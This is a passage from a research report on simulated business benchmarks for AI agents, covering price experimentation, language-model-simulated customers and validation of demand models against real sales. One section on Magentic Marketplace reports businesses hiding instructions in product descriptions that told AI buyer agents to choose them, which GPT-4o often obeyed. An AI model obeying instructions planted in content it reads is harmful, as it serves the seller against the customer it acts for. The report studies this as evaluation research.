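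The agent returns to $1.50 and sells 13.75 cans a day, as its estimate predicts. More days at that price confirm the estimate without testing the slope. The agent earns $6.88 a day instead of $10.21 and can't detect the mistake from its sales record. Den Boer calls such a self-confirming mistake an *indeterminate equilibrium*.

Den Boer and Zwart (2014) proved in *Simultaneously Learning and Optimizing Using Controlled Variance Pricing* that greedy pricing can fail in this way. With linear demand and normally distributed noise, the seller's price has a positive probability of staying at the highest permitted level forever, even though the best price is lower. That probability may be tiny, and a manager who noticed the problem would raise the limit. But their simulations suggest that prices also settle at wrong values inside the permitted range, and almost never at the right one. In 2016 den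 Boer still listed proving this as an open problem.

Den Boer and Zwart's remedy, *controlled variance pricing*, adds one rule to greedy pricing. The seller keeps a "taboo interval" around the average of all its past prices. If the price that looks best falls inside the interval, the seller charges the one that looks best outside it. The interval slowly shrinks, so the experiments become smaller as the estimate improves. For a broad class of demand models, den Boer and Zwart showed that the seller eventually learns the best price and that its regret grows only slightly faster than the square root of time.

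Keskin and Zeevi found that many methods work as long as prices vary enough and don't stray too far from the current best guess. One method requires each price to differ from the average of past prices by a minimum amount that shrinks with the fourth root of time. If the minimum starts at 40 cents, it falls to 20 cents in period 16 and 10 cents in period 256. Another method sets aside a number of test days that grows with the square root of time. In its simplest setting, a seller would charge each of two test prices for 19 days of the year and its current best guess for the other 327.

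A fixed schedule of experiments is also a mistake over a long period. A seller that tests a price every Monday indefinitely keeps losing money to gather information it no longer needs, so its total loss grows in proportion to time, as it does for a seller that stops learning.

Limited stock can make deliberate price experiments less necessary. *Dynamic Pricing and Learning with Finite Inventories* (Zwart and den Boer, 2015) studies goods that must be sold by a deadline, such as airline seats. The best price depends on how many seats and how much time are left, so a seller that always charges what it currently thinks is the best price (greedy pricing) varies its prices anyway. With a small modification, greedy pricing keeps regret, the revenue lost by not knowing demand in advance, to roughly the square of the logarithm of time. A supermarket agent that marks down food near its expiry date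 gets some of this variation without planning a test, but a vending agent that can reorder every week has less reason to change its prices.

### When more than the price changes

The calculations in the can example assume that only the price differs between the days at $2.00 and the days at $2.20. The simulators in this report break that assumption in several ways.

Higher demand on weekends can make a price increase appear to raise sales. Suppose weekend demand is 20 percent higher and the agent tests $2.20 on a Saturday and Sunday. It sells about 10.2 cans a day, compared with ten on weekdays at $2.00, and may conclude that customers prefer the higher price. Comparing whole weeks solves this problem but doesn't account for seasons. If the agent charges one price for five weeks and another for the next five, it can mistake the effect of summer arriving for the effect of the price. Alternating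 prices from week to week can reduce this error.

Seasons can also change the best price, although they do not in most of these simulators. In RetailBench, the seasonal terms in Zhang and colleagues' equation for a product's attraction alter customers' sensitivity to price, so the best price found in January may be wrong for July. In *Chasing Demand*, Keskin and Zeevi (2015) study sellers whose demand model changes over time. They limit the total change and derive a minimum amount by which any pricing method must fall short of what a seller who knew the changes in advance could achieve. In such a market, using old sales records reduces noise, but customers may have changed their behavior since then.

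Promotions combine a lower price with extra attention. On the straight line, a 30 percent discount on the can would raise sales by 45 percent. The promotional boost in E-Commerce Bench's largest sale multiplies the resulting demand by 3.5, bringing it to about five times its usual level before the capacity limits apply. An agent that attributes the whole increase to the discount will greatly overestimate its customers' sensitivity to price and may charge too little for the rest of the year.

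Stockouts hide the difference in demand between prices. If the machine holds only six cans, it sells out on most days at both $2.00 and $2.20, so the price increase appears not to affect demand. Den Boer and Zwart's proofs assume that the seller always has enough stock. In RetailBench, the best run by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had at least one product short of stock on 137 of 180 days. When comparing prices for a product, an agent should leave out the days when that product ran short, or treat sales on those days as a minimum estimate of demand.

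A seller has more to learn about demand when its products are substitutes. If every product's price can affect every other product's sales, Keskin and Zeevi's linear model has n² + n unknown numbers for n products: six for two products, 156 for the twelve slots of a vending machine and 1,640 for the 40 products on a RetailBench shelf. The seller also has to vary prices in different combinations, because if it always moves the prices of cola and lemonade together, it cannot tell how many customers would switch between them.

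An agent can avoid most of this price testing by assuming a choice model like the one in AutoVend, which needs only a popularity figure for each product and a few numbers shared by all products. The assumption helps in a simulator that uses such a model, but it would mislead an agent in MerchantBench, where each product's sales don't depend on the other products.

### How agents use their prices

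Agents in E-Commerce Bench rarely experiment with a price once they have set it. Only 0.66 percent of their tool calls change prices, and nine of the 18 models Fan and colleagues tested average fewer than three such calls a year. These counts may understate the variation in prices, since an agent can also list similar products at different prices or join a promotion. But three changes a year, across up to four stores, are too few to test individual products systematically.

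The shortage of price tests is more striking because rounding is the only source of randomness in this simulator's daily sales. If demand for the can followed the same straight line there, the store would sell exactly ten cans in a day at $2.00 and eight or nine at $2.20. The agent would still have to allow for the weekday, events and the store's growing reputation, but it could learn in a week what takes two months with Poisson noise.

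Testing prices takes up some of the agent's limited time and memory. Every tool except the one that skips to the next day uses part of a 600-minute working day. The program also deletes the oldest messages when the agent's history reaches 120,000 tokens, which takes about fifty rounds of tool calls. Only a store of up to 20 notes is safe from deletion. An agent that changes a price in March and wants to judge the result in May has to write down the old price, the sales and anything else that changed.

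Real companies often avoid price experiments too. Keskin and Zeevi cite a Boston Consulting Group report that pricing executives usually do not experiment, and note that banks often leave loan rates unchanged for long periods. But a real price test can annoy customers and provoke competitors. An agent has less reason to avoid testing prices in a simulator whose customers do not remember yesterday's price.

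RetailBench measures how good the agents' prices are instead of how often they change them. After each run, Zhang and colleagues estimate the most profitable price for each product from its past sales and costs, then calculate how far the agent's price was from that estimate, as a percentage. Of the seven models they tested, GPT-5.5 came closest, with an average distance of 17.92 percent. This result comes from one run, and for models with several runs, they used the best one.

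If demand is a straight line, the formula for lost profit gives a loss of about 11 percent for a 17.92 percent pricing error on the can, whose margin is 54 percent of its best price. With a margin of 25 percent, the same error loses about half the profit. Pricing skill could therefore matter much more in a supermarket with thin margins than in a vending machine, although the average error alone doesn't show how much profit GPT-5.5 lost.

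Limited attention may explain part of the error. The models ordered or repriced between one and eight products a day on average, while the store sold more than 30 different products a day in the longest runs. Missing information does not explain the error, because GPT-5.5 had looked up every type of evidence that Zhang and colleagues considered necessary before 97 percent of its orders and price changes. For a price change, this evidence was the current price, cost, stock and recent sales. GPT-5.5 could also run Python code to analyse the figures.

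Zhang and colleagues also ran a fixed set of rules, which they call an oracle, and its prices were only 1.98 percent from the estimated optimum. For each product, the oracle charges whichever price brought the highest average profit over the past 30 days. The comparison favors the oracle because the estimated optimum comes from the same kind of calculation. Neither uses the simulator's true demand model, so if nobody has ever tried the best price, the oracle cannot choose it and the estimate may miss it too.

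The gap between the oracle's final net worth of 131,510 and GPT-5.5's 24,351 doesn't isolate the value of better pricing either, because the oracle can see each supplier's hidden quality score and the exact effects of news events, and it manages 38 products a day. A fairer test of price learning would compare the agent with a method such as controlled variance pricing, using the same sales records and leaving every other decision unchanged. AutoVend measures this skill more directly because it calculates the agents' pricing regret, as discussed in "What separates high-scoring agents from low-scoring ones".

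## Customers played by language models

A demand formula uses only a few numbers about a product. Most formulas have no term for an agent rewriting a product description, apologising for a late delivery or stocking an unfamiliar snack. A test designer can instead describe a customer and a product to a language model, state a price and ask whether the customer would buy. Vending-Bench does not simulate purchases this way, since its language model only supplies the numbers for a formula.

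### From answers to a demand curve

In the simplest version, a researcher gives one model the same prompt many times, as if surveying many shoppers. The prompt describes a grocery shop, a product and its price, and the model answers "purchase" or "not purchase". The model's output is partly random, so the answers can differ. If 30 out of 50 are "purchase", the estimated chance of a sale at that price is 60 percent. The researcher repeats this at other prices and multiplies each percentage by the number of shoppers to get a demand curve.

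With fifty answers from the model, the standard error is about 7 percentage points. Collecting more answers reduces it, but this only makes the estimate of the model's behavior more precise, and the model may still behave differently from real customers.

To make the answers vary as people's do, researchers usually add a *persona*, a short description of a particular customer. *LLM-Powered Virtual Population for Demand Simulation and Pricing* (Huang and Wang, 2026) took its personas from the records of the clothing chain H&M. Huang and Wang grouped customers by age, purchase frequency, usual price and favourite category, and kept the 50 largest groups. For each persona, they gave OpenAI's GPT-5 mini a product's description and photo, and it estimated the probability of a purchase at each price. They then averaged these probabilities, using weights fitted to past sales.

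The raw probabilities can be far too high. In one example, a frequent trouser buyer had a 95 percent chance of buying a pair of jeans at $11.99 and a 64 percent chance at $19.99. Huang and Wang therefore tested a correction that converts each probability q into log-odds, rescales them and converts them back:

corrected log-odds = a + b × log(q/(1 − q))

The correction's parameters, a and b, are fitted to real sales. The correction keeps the order of the answers but can change the best price. Based on the raw answers, $19.99 is the better price, bringing in $12.79 per shopper against $11.39 at the lower price. With invented values of −5 for a and 1 for b, the probability of a purchase falls to 11.3 percent at the lower price and 1.2 percent at $19.99. The lower price then brings in more, at $1.36 per shopper against 24 cents.

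### *Homo silicus* and willingness to pay

Much of this work builds on *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (Horton, Filippas and Manning, 2023). Economists often reason about *Homo economicus*, an imaginary person who rationally pursues fixed preferences. Horton and his co-authors proposed *Homo silicus*, a language model that a researcher gives money, information and preferences and then places in a scenario. When they repeated well-known economic experiments this way, the results were qualitatively similar to the originals. A shop simulator must get the size of customers' reactions right as well as their direction, because the best price depends on both. All three authors have a financial interest in Expected Parrot, a company that sells such simulations.

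James Brand, Ayelet Israeli and Donald Ngwe applied the idea to shopping, also in 2023. In slides from a later talk (2024), they reported that GPT's answers had several basic properties of consumer demand. Purchases fell as prices rose, and also depended on income and earlier purchases.

*Using LLMs for Market Research* (Brand, Israeli and Ngwe, 2025) estimates *willingness to pay*, the most a customer would pay for a product or feature. A language model repeatedly chooses between two products or buys neither. A statistical model then gives each feature and each dollar of price a weight. In a pilot study of toothpaste, fluoride had a weight of 1.647 and a dollar had a weight of −0.484. Dividing 1.647 by 0.484 gives a value of $3.40 for fluoride, close to the $3.27 from an earlier survey of people. For removing aluminium from deodorant, the language model's figure was $0.91, less than half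 the human figure of $1.97.

Brand and his colleagues then ran five new surveys of about 300 people each. People valued fluoride at $2.60, but GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers implied a value of $8.20. In the pilot, which had a simpler design, the same model's answers had implied $4.42 to $4.95. Brand and his colleagues think the model's valuation rose because they added flavours and more brand combinations to the prompt, which barely affected people's valuations.

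### What else changes with the price

In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (2023), George Gui and Olivier Toubia found a more basic problem. They tested 40 supermarket products at 11 prices each, from zero to twice the regular price. About 1,000 Americans said whether they would buy each product at a randomly chosen price. GPT-4o mini answered the same question 50 times for each product at each price.

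People bought steadily less as prices rose, but the model's purchases first rose and then fell, even when Gui and Toubia left out the price of zero. One of the demand formulas in E-Commerce Bench produces a similar rise and fall by design.

The prompt gives a price without stating that an experimenter chose it, and the model fills in the rest of the scene from patterns in its training text. In real shops, a high price usually goes with other differences, such as expensive rival products. When the experimenter raises the price in the prompt, the model may therefore answer as if other things about the shop had changed too. Its answers then combine the effect of the price with the effects of those other changes, a problem statisticians call *confounding*.

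When a survey of people assigns prices at random, a respondent's income and memory of past prices don't depend on the price they see, because both existed before the survey. A simulated customer's background comes from the prompt, so the price in the prompt can affect it even when prices are assigned at random.

To check this explanation, Gui and Toubia asked the model to fill in missing details. When they raised the current price, the model also gave higher prices for the customer's last purchase and for a competing brand, and a later expiry date. All three changes make an expensive product look like a better deal.

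Suppose that when the price of the can of drink from the earlier sections, with straight-line demand, rises, simulated customers also imagine that rival drinks have become more expensive, which wins back half of the lost sales. The elasticity falls from 1.5 to 0.75, and the most profitable price rises from $2.17 to $2.83. A simulator with these customers would reward an agent for charging $2.83, but with the original demand that price would earn $6.88 a day, compared with $10.21 at $2.17.

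Gui and Toubia argue that better models alone cannot remove the problem, because the prompt is ambiguous. It can be read as a question about what customers would do if someone set the price at $3, or about what customers do in places where the price happens to be $3. The correct answers differ, so a model that always answers one question correctly must get the other wrong.

### Telling the model about the experiment

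Specifying the missing details does not fully solve the problem. Gui and Toubia gave the model 500 personas per product, which improved the demand curve but did not fully correct it. They then fixed the price of a rival to Coca-Cola at $8.26. The simulated customers bought Coca-Cola whenever it cost $8.26 or less and never when it cost more. Mentioning the rival's price in the prompt made it decisive, although real shoppers often don't notice it.

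Adding more personal details also had mixed results. With 14 demographic facts, the model's purchase rates differed from people's by an average of 22.5 percentage points. Adding a score for how easily the person spends money cut the error to 9.7 points, but adding further psychological and financial measures raised it again to about 19. *Augmenting Survey Data with Generative AI* (2026) reports that details beyond demographics greatly improved predictions of how much money people would want for giving up various goods. More context can therefore help, but a designer needs human data to tell how much to include.

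Gui and Toubia prefer to describe the experiment to the model, which they call *unblinding*. In the new prompt, they ask the model to act as an expert and predict a customer's answer. They tell it that the price is drawn at random from a stated range, and that the customer sees only one price and doesn't know about the randomisation. This reduced the error in every GPT model they tested, by between 1 percent and more than 60 percent.

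| Version of GPT-4o mini | Average error, design hidden | Average error, design explained |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 53.2 points | 39.7 points |
| Trained on the human survey, design hidden | 13.4 points | 12.8 points |
| Trained on the human survey, design explained | 13.0 points | 11.3 points |

Gui and Toubia tested the trained versions on product groups left out of the training. Training on human answers removed far more of the error in purchase rates than the new prompt did. With the new prompt but without that training, purchase rates were still off by about 40 percentage points, which is too much for setting prices.

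The two prompts also differ in more than one way. The original tells the model to be a customer, while the new one asks for an expert's prediction. The stated price range may also help, because its midpoint is the product's regular price, which a shopper would not learn from a price tag. In a simulated business, the designer could tell the model that the agent chose the price and that the product is otherwise unchanged. But an agent may change its suppliers or stock at the same time as its prices, so the prompt would have to describe those changes correctly every day.

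### Four tests of a simulated customer

Researchers can test whether simulated purchases fall as the price rises, whether the average answer matches the human average, whether answers vary as much as people's do, and whether the model predicts how people will react to a change it has not seen. A model can pass some of these tests and fail others.

A falling demand curve is the easiest pattern to produce with simulated customers. In *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025), a simulated shopper chose between brands of nappies, with 1,000 runs at each price. Pampers' market share fell as its price rose, except for small increases at $35 and $40. *What Makes a Sale?* (2026), which simulates both sellers and buyers, compares the elasticity of buyers with price-conscious personas to that of other buyers. A difference in the expected direction may only show that the model follows its persona,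 and checking whether the size of the difference is realistic requires data from people.

### Matching the average

The most favourable result comes from *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier, Rismal and colleagues, 2025), which used 57 surveys about personal care products with 9,300 human responses. Models asked for a numerical rating produced unrealistic patterns, so the researchers let them answer in ordinary sentences. A program then compared each answer with reference statements for the points on the rating scale. This method reached 90 percent of human *test–retest reliability*, the agreement between people's answers when they take the same survey twice. The researchers work for PyMC Labs and the toothpaste maker Colgate-Palmolive. The surveys measured how likely people said they were to buy, not whether they bought, so the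 result does not by itself show how sales respond to price.

A more ambitious approach uses *digital twins*, language models that each imitate one real person using that person's answers to earlier questions. For *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions, including Gui and Toubia's pricing questions, over three sessions. They repeated some of the questions in a fourth session to see how often people gave the same answer.

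On questions the researchers had held back, the twins were 71.7 percent accurate, compared with 81.7 percent for people repeating their own answers. That is 88 percent of the human level, but random guessing scored 59.2 percent, so the twins improved on guessing by a little over half as much as people did. The twins' average demand curve fell as price rose, except for free products, and was generally closer to the human curve than the one Gui and Toubia had obtained without personal data.

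*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test with less encouraging results. In it, 1,784 people from the same panel took part in 19 new studies with 164 measured outcomes. The twins' average answer differed from the human average by about a third of a standard deviation. The researchers calculated that a survey of about ten people would estimate the human average roughly as well.

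### Matching the differences between people

A simulator can match the average amount customers would pay and still produce the wrong demand curve. Suppose each of 100 customers will buy one can if the price is within their limit, the limits average $2, and each can costs the agent $1. If the limits are spread evenly between $1 and $3, the best price is $2, which sells 50 cans for a profit of $50. If every limit is exactly $2, the same price sells 100 cans for a profit of $100, but a price of $2.05 sells none.

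The digital twins varied too little. Their answers had a smaller standard deviation than people's in 154 of the 164 outcomes that Peng and colleagues measured. Detailed personal data also improved the predictions less than one might expect:

| What the model knows about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
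| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Accuracy here measures how close each twin's answer came to the person's own answer. Correlation measures how well the twins' answers predicted which people would answer higher and which lower. The full data improved the correlation, but a value of 0.2 is weak.

These results come from GPT-4.1. Peng and colleagues also tried other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but the highest correlation they found was 0.232, from GPT-4.1 with less randomness in its answers. Newer or generally more capable models therefore did not necessarily imitate people better.

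Models can also exaggerate the differences between groups. In the laptop study by Brand and colleagues, people earning less than $50,000 valued an extra gigabyte of memory at $17.80, and people earning more than $150,000 valued it at $19.40. When GPT-3.5 Turbo simulated these groups, the values were −$4.40 for low earners and $99.60 for high earners. The simulated low earners declined to buy 95 percent of the time, while about half of the real people in each group declined. An agent selling to such simulated customers would learn to charge rich neighbourhoods much more than real buyers there would accept.

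*When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (Tigre and Souto, 2026) separates two causes of such errors. A simulated panel may contain the wrong mix of customers, or it may give the wrong answers for the right customers. Reweighting the personas can correct the mix but not the answers. Tigre and Souto applied their checks to the Twin-2K-500 data and found no pricing failure for the whole sample, but the simulated customers did not meet the paper's standard of trust for particular groups of customers.

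### Predicting a change nobody has tried

An agent is most likely to need simulated customers for a product, price or offer that has no sales history. Brand and colleagues tested this with a laptop that had a built-in projector. GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers implied that customers would pay about $1,074 for the projector, nearly three times the human figure. After the model was *fine-tuned* (trained further) on a survey about ordinary laptops, its estimate closely matched the human one. GPT-4o's estimate, $333, was close to the human figure without fine-tuning.

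Fine-tuning on answers about ordinary toothpaste also improved the estimate for a pancake flavour, which reduced the toothpaste's value to people by about $7 compared with mint. The original model gave the flavour a positive value. The fine-tuned model gave it −$2.40, which had the right sign but greatly understated people's dislike. Training on laptops made several estimates for tablets worse. Brand and colleagues suggest using models to narrow down ideas before testing them on people.

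A model may also reproduce a famous result because its training data described that result. Peng and colleagues tested the *default effect*, people's tendency to keep a preselected option. The twins showed a strong effect in a classic version of the experiment but none in a new version. They also did not show the *compromise effect*, in which people favour a middle option over two extremes. A shop relies on this effect when it adds an expensive bottle of wine to help sell a medium-priced one, so the tactic might fail when an agent tries it on simulated customers.

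Huang and Wang come closer to real behaviour because they use sales instead of survey answers. They fitted their model to 60 H&M products, all trousers, and predicted daily sales of 40 others. The average error was 1.38 units with the correction to the probabilities and 1.44 without it. A simple statistical model that had no personas and didn't use GPT-5 mini was almost as accurate, with an average error of 1.46 units.

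Huang and Wang's pricing result is harder to interpret. With about 73 sales records, their method chose prices for new products that earned over 90 percent of the best possible revenue. But H&M's records cover only the prices the company charged each day, so Huang and Wang generated the sales with a fitted version of their own model and also used it to score the prices. The result shows that the method learns quickly when its assumptions are true, but real customers might not satisfy them.

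### Markets where both sides are models

Buyers can also be AI agents that shop on someone's behalf. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market in which language models play both the buyers and the businesses. The buyers are instructed to get the best deal for a customer, so they do not imitate human shoppers.

In the larger version of the market, 100 customers each want something specific from 300 businesses, such as a particular Mexican dish at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The buyer searches for restaurants, asks them questions, receives offers and pays for one. A customer's benefit is:

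value × fit − price

The customer's benefit is the order's value multiplied by its fit, minus the price paid. Fit is one if the order includes everything the customer asked for and zero otherwise. The value is twice the average price of the items. If a customer wants a dish that costs $11 on average at a restaurant with live music, a suitable order at $10 gives a benefit of $12, while a $9 order from a restaurant without live music gives a loss of $9.

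When the market showed buyers the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total benefit. When buyers had to search for themselves, increasing the number of search results from three to 100 reduced the total benefit by 4.3 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and 65.4 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.

One reason may be that buyers accepted early offers. Across the models, they chose the first offer 60 to 100 percent of the time and the third almost never. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the first offer every time in some conditions. Bansal and colleagues estimate that replying first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage, although it was only 4.5-fold with GPT-4.1 and building contractors. The stronger models did not show the same preference for businesses at the top of a search list.

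These percentages show that better offers would often arrive too late for the buyer to consider them. In a simulated shop with such customers, an agent could profit more from answering quickly than from lowering its prices. The percentages alone don't measure how much customers lost, because taking the first of several equally good offers does no harm.

Later studies did not repeat the experiment, but they suggest that order still matters. *PriceBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that book travel, counts a model's choices as preferences only if the model has shown that it does not simply take the first option. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), an October study of AI shopping agents, reports a strong bias towards early options, which any test based on choices must control for. *MALLES* (2026), which trains models on real transactions and compares them with 1,000 purchase records, shuffles the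 products for the same reason. It is still unclear whether the newest models would accept first offers as often as the 2025 models did.

### Reactions to words and new products

The best reason to use language models as customers is that they can respond to things a formula leaves out. They can read a product description, look at a photo, ask whether a snack contains nuts or complain about a melted chocolate bar. Testing how an agent handles an angry customer requires a simulated customer that can write the complaint and react to the reply. *What Makes a Sale?* simulates a whole sale this way, from the seller's pitch to the buyer's review, and compares the simulated ratings with real ones.

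But language models may not react to text as human customers would. In Magentic Marketplace, some businesses added false awards or invented customer praise to their descriptions. This attracted more payments from several weaker models, as it might from people, but had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Other businesses hid instructions in their descriptions that told buyers to choose them. These businesses often received all the payments from GPT-4o, although a human customer would probably find such a description strange and go elsewhere.

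*A Cue's Hidden Price* measures the effect of marketing text by how much more a product can cost before the AI shopper stops choosing it. The models responded to some kinds of marketing and not others, and their responses did not simply match people's. An agent that improved its product descriptions for such customers might therefore learn to write for language models rather than for people.

A designer can combine the two approaches by using a formula to set how many units customers buy and a language model to write what they say. E-Commerce Bench already divides the work this way for its suppliers. The drawback is that a good answer to a complaint doesn't affect later sales unless the designer links the two. A language model could rate the agent's reply and the formula could turn that rating into repeat purchases, but the designer would still need evidence from real customers to decide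 how many purchases each rating should produce.

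## Checking simulated demand against real sales

In a table comparing six business tests, Fan and colleagues mark three as using real data: RetailBench, MerchantBench and their own E-Commerce Bench. This label may mean only that some numbers in the demand model come from real records. A stronger claim is that the finished model reproduces real sales that were not used to fit it. The strongest claim is that the model predicts the effect of an action that does not appear in the records, such as doubling the price of cola.

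A pricing score is realistic only if the model correctly predicts how customers respond to price, because agents can charge prices that the real seller never tried. A model can match later sales well and still get this response wrong. AutoVend is a good example of checking simulated demand against real sales, because its designers described exactly what they tested.

### Fitting AutoVend to 99 machines

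Shi and colleagues built AutoVend from six months of orders at 99 machines belonging to a commercial vending company. The machines sold 220,128 units, or about 12 per machine per day if every machine ran the whole time. The simulated catalogue includes 1,372 products, which account for 89.3 percent of those sales.

Shi and colleagues measure a product's popularity as units sold relative to the days machines offered it, with days at busy machines counting for more. A product with few records could look very popular by luck, so they pull each estimate towards the average for similar products. They also estimate whether each type of site prefers drinks or snacks. An office machine may sell mostly drinks only because its operator stocked mostly drinks, so they compare its sales with the mix they would expect from the products on its shelves. They then scale each machine's demand so that a typical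 shelf sells as much as the real machine did on average.

When the total attraction of a machine's shelf rises by 1 percent, its daily sales rise by an estimated 0.318 percent. Daily sales also vary much more than they would if purchases were independent. At the dispersion estimated for the median machine, a machine averaging 12 sales a day typically deviates from that average by about eight units, compared with 3.5 under a Poisson distribution. The variance is more than five times as large, so an agent testing a price change across a whole machine needs at least five times as many days.

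### Eight weeks of later sales

Shi and colleagues set aside the last eight weeks of data for testing and re-estimated these figures from the earlier records. They reconstructed what 67 machines stocked on each day of the test period, ran the demand model on that stock 100 times with different random numbers, and compared the results with real sales.

Total simulated sales came within 0.7 percent of the real total. This is the easiest comparison to do well on, because a machine that sells too much in the simulation can cancel out one that sells too little. The weekly error for individual machines does not allow this:

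weekly error = sum of |real sales − simulated sales| / sum of real sales

Suppose two machines really sold 50 and 100 units in a week, and the simulator gives 75 and 80. The simulated total is only 3 percent too high, but the errors of 25 and 20 units add up to 45, so the weekly error is 45/150, or 0.30. AutoVend's error was 0.473, or about 47 units for every 100 sold.

Some of that error is unavoidable. With noise as large as Shi and colleagues measured, even someone who knew the true average of a machine selling 12 items a day would have a weekly error above 0.2. They also compared the model with two simple forecasts. Repeating each machine's average from the previous four weeks gave an error of 0.561, while keeping its earlier sales level and dividing it equally among the products on the shelf gave 0.606. The model's error was 16 percent lower than that of the better forecast. However,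 the model had an advantage over a true forecast because it received the real stock on every shelf, which partly reflects what customers have been buying.

Shi and colleagues also compared the mix of products sold. They calculated the share of sales that would have to move between product groups for the simulated mix to match the real one. This was 15.3 percent for the model and 20.6 percent for the equal division. When they gave every product the same popularity, the model's figure rose to 23.8 percent, so the popularity estimates improve the match.

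They also ranked the products in each machine by simulated sales and by real sales. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. The median machine scored 0.577. Swapping the first and third products in a list of five would give a score of 0.6. The simulator usually separates popular products from unpopular ones but often gets their exact order wrong.

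These results moderately support using AutoVend to judge what an agent stocks. If the operators changed their product range during the eight weeks, the test also covers some ranges that were not in the earlier records.

### Any elasticity would have passed

The test doesn't check how simulated demand responds to price, because Shi and colleagues ran it with every product at its reference price. AutoVend's constant-elasticity price term raises the ratio of price to reference price to a power set by the elasticity. At the reference price this ratio is one, so the term is also one, and the model would have produced the same sales with an elasticity of 0.3 or 10.

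Shi and colleagues state that the price responses are unvalidated "by design", so AutoVend's elasticities of 2.4 to 3.5 remain assumptions. The effects of weather and holidays are also unvalidated, because the test used neutral conditions. Shi and colleagues also chose how much faster a fuller machine sells.

If the agent raises every price in a machine by 1 percent, the assumed elasticities reduce the shelf's attraction by 2.4 to 3.5 percent. The measured figure of 0.318 then converts this into a fall in sales of about 0.8 to 1.1 percent on a typical shelf. But that figure comes from changes in what the machines stocked, and customers might respond quite differently to a shelf that is less attractive because everything on it costs more.

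An indirect argument for elasticities in this range is based on profit margins. If elasticity is constant, a seller of one product who charges the profit-maximizing price has a margin of one divided by the elasticity. AutoVend's margins of 30 to 40 percent on drinks would imply elasticities of 2.5 to 3.3, close to the chosen range, but its margins of 50 to 60 percent on snacks would imply only 1.7 to 2.0. This is weak evidence in any case, because the margins are also assumptions and a machine's products compete with one another.

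### What the other simulators take from data

The other environments use real records for different parts of the demand model, but none of their designers describes testing the model against sales data that was not used to fit it.

| Environment | From real records | Chosen or generated | Source of the response to price |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVend | Product popularity, site preferences, sales levels, daily noise | Margins, shelf lives, weather and holiday effects | The designers' choice |
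| RetailBench | Products, starting prices, costs, number of shoppers | Supplier quality, returns, effects of reviews and news | An estimate from supermarket records |
| MerchantBench | Daily orders, supplier prices, product and supplier ratings | Growth and decline of a listing's exposure | A hidden elasticity for each product, of unstated origin |
| E-Commerce Bench | Products, ranges of monthly sales, return-rate bands, holiday dates | Seasonal curves, reputation effects, supplier attributes | Four curves that the designers set after analysing platform logs |
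| Vending-Bench | Product and supplier names | Reference prices and base sales | A language model |

RetailBench is the only one of the five whose designers report estimating price sensitivity from recorded prices and sales. Zhang and colleagues used data from one Dominick's store from June 1991 to December 1995 and picked the 96 products with the most complete records, which probably sell more steadily than the average supermarket product. Other parts of the simulation use different sources, such as a 2023 collection of Amazon reviews for shoppers' comments. Zhang and colleagues describe the result as a "controlled stress test" and do not present it as a way to forecast a real store's finances.

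MerchantBench follows real day-to-day demand most closely, because Shi and colleagues replay each product's actual order history from June 2025 to May 2026. The simulator automatically reproduces that history at the reference price, before adjustments for the store's rating and the listing's exposure, so a close match would not be evidence that the model works. The orders also come from a wholesale marketplace, while the simulated store sells to consumers at a markup.

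Replaying orders also separates them from the prices that helped produce them. Total demand in the data peaks at two Chinese shopping festivals, 618 in June and 11.11 in November, when sellers commonly offer discounts. The demand equation uses a single reference price for each product, and that price does not fall during the festivals. An agent can therefore receive the extra festival orders without offering a discount.

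In E-Commerce Bench, the records give only a wide range of monthly sales for each category, and Fan and colleagues start from the middle of it. When they scale this down to one store, they include a factor set by hand for each type of store. It ranges from 0.2 for shoes and bags to 9 for food and drink, so this factor alone can change base sales 45-fold.

Vending-Bench's demand figures are GPT-4o's guesses and are not based on sales records. GPT-4o's training data may have included published estimates of elasticity, and its guesses could be reasonable, but Backlund and Petersson had no real sales to compare them with because the vending machine was simulated.

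### Why sales records can mislead

Researchers who fit a demand model, like agents, can confuse the effect of a price with that of a weekend or a promotion. An agent can run a better test, but a researcher with old records has only the prices that someone else chose, usually for reasons connected with demand.

The can from the earlier sections has an elasticity of 1.5 at $2.00. If its owner charges $2.20 only in summer, when demand is 30 percent higher, the can sells more at the higher price. If the owner charges $1.80 only while a poster raises demand by 30 percent, the 10 percent price cut seems to raise sales by 50 percent, an elasticity of 5. The same customers can appear to ignore higher prices or to be very sensitive to them, depending on when the owner changes the price.

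More years of data do not solve this if the owner repeats the pattern every year. A researcher can adjust for temperature and advertising when the records include them, but a manager may have reacted to something nobody wrote down, such as a concert next door. If the price never changes, the records contain no information about how customers respond to price.

Comparing different products is no more reliable. A cheap phone case may sell badly because it is ugly or appears on the tenth page of search results. Across a whole category, sales may be highest near the usual price even if every product would sell more at a discount. This could be why discounts reduce sales in some E-Commerce Bench categories, although Fan and colleagues do not explain how they chose the curve for each category.

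RetailBench's estimates may have the same problem. Zhang and colleagues' equation accounts for the season but not for advertising or special displays. If Dominick's advertised its discounts, the estimated effect of a lower price would include the effect of the advertising.

To measure elasticity, researchers need price changes that are unrelated to shifts in demand. The most reliable way to get them is to choose prices at random.

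### What random prices revealed in supermarkets

*Observational price variation in scanner data cannot reproduce experimental price elasticities* (Bray, Sanders and Stamatopoulos, 2024) analyses a pricing experiment at a grocery chain in the American Midwest. Over 35 weeks, the experiment generated 389,890 random prices for 409 products in 82 stores. Another 34 stores served as controls, and their ordinary price changes provided a conventional estimate of price elasticity for comparison.

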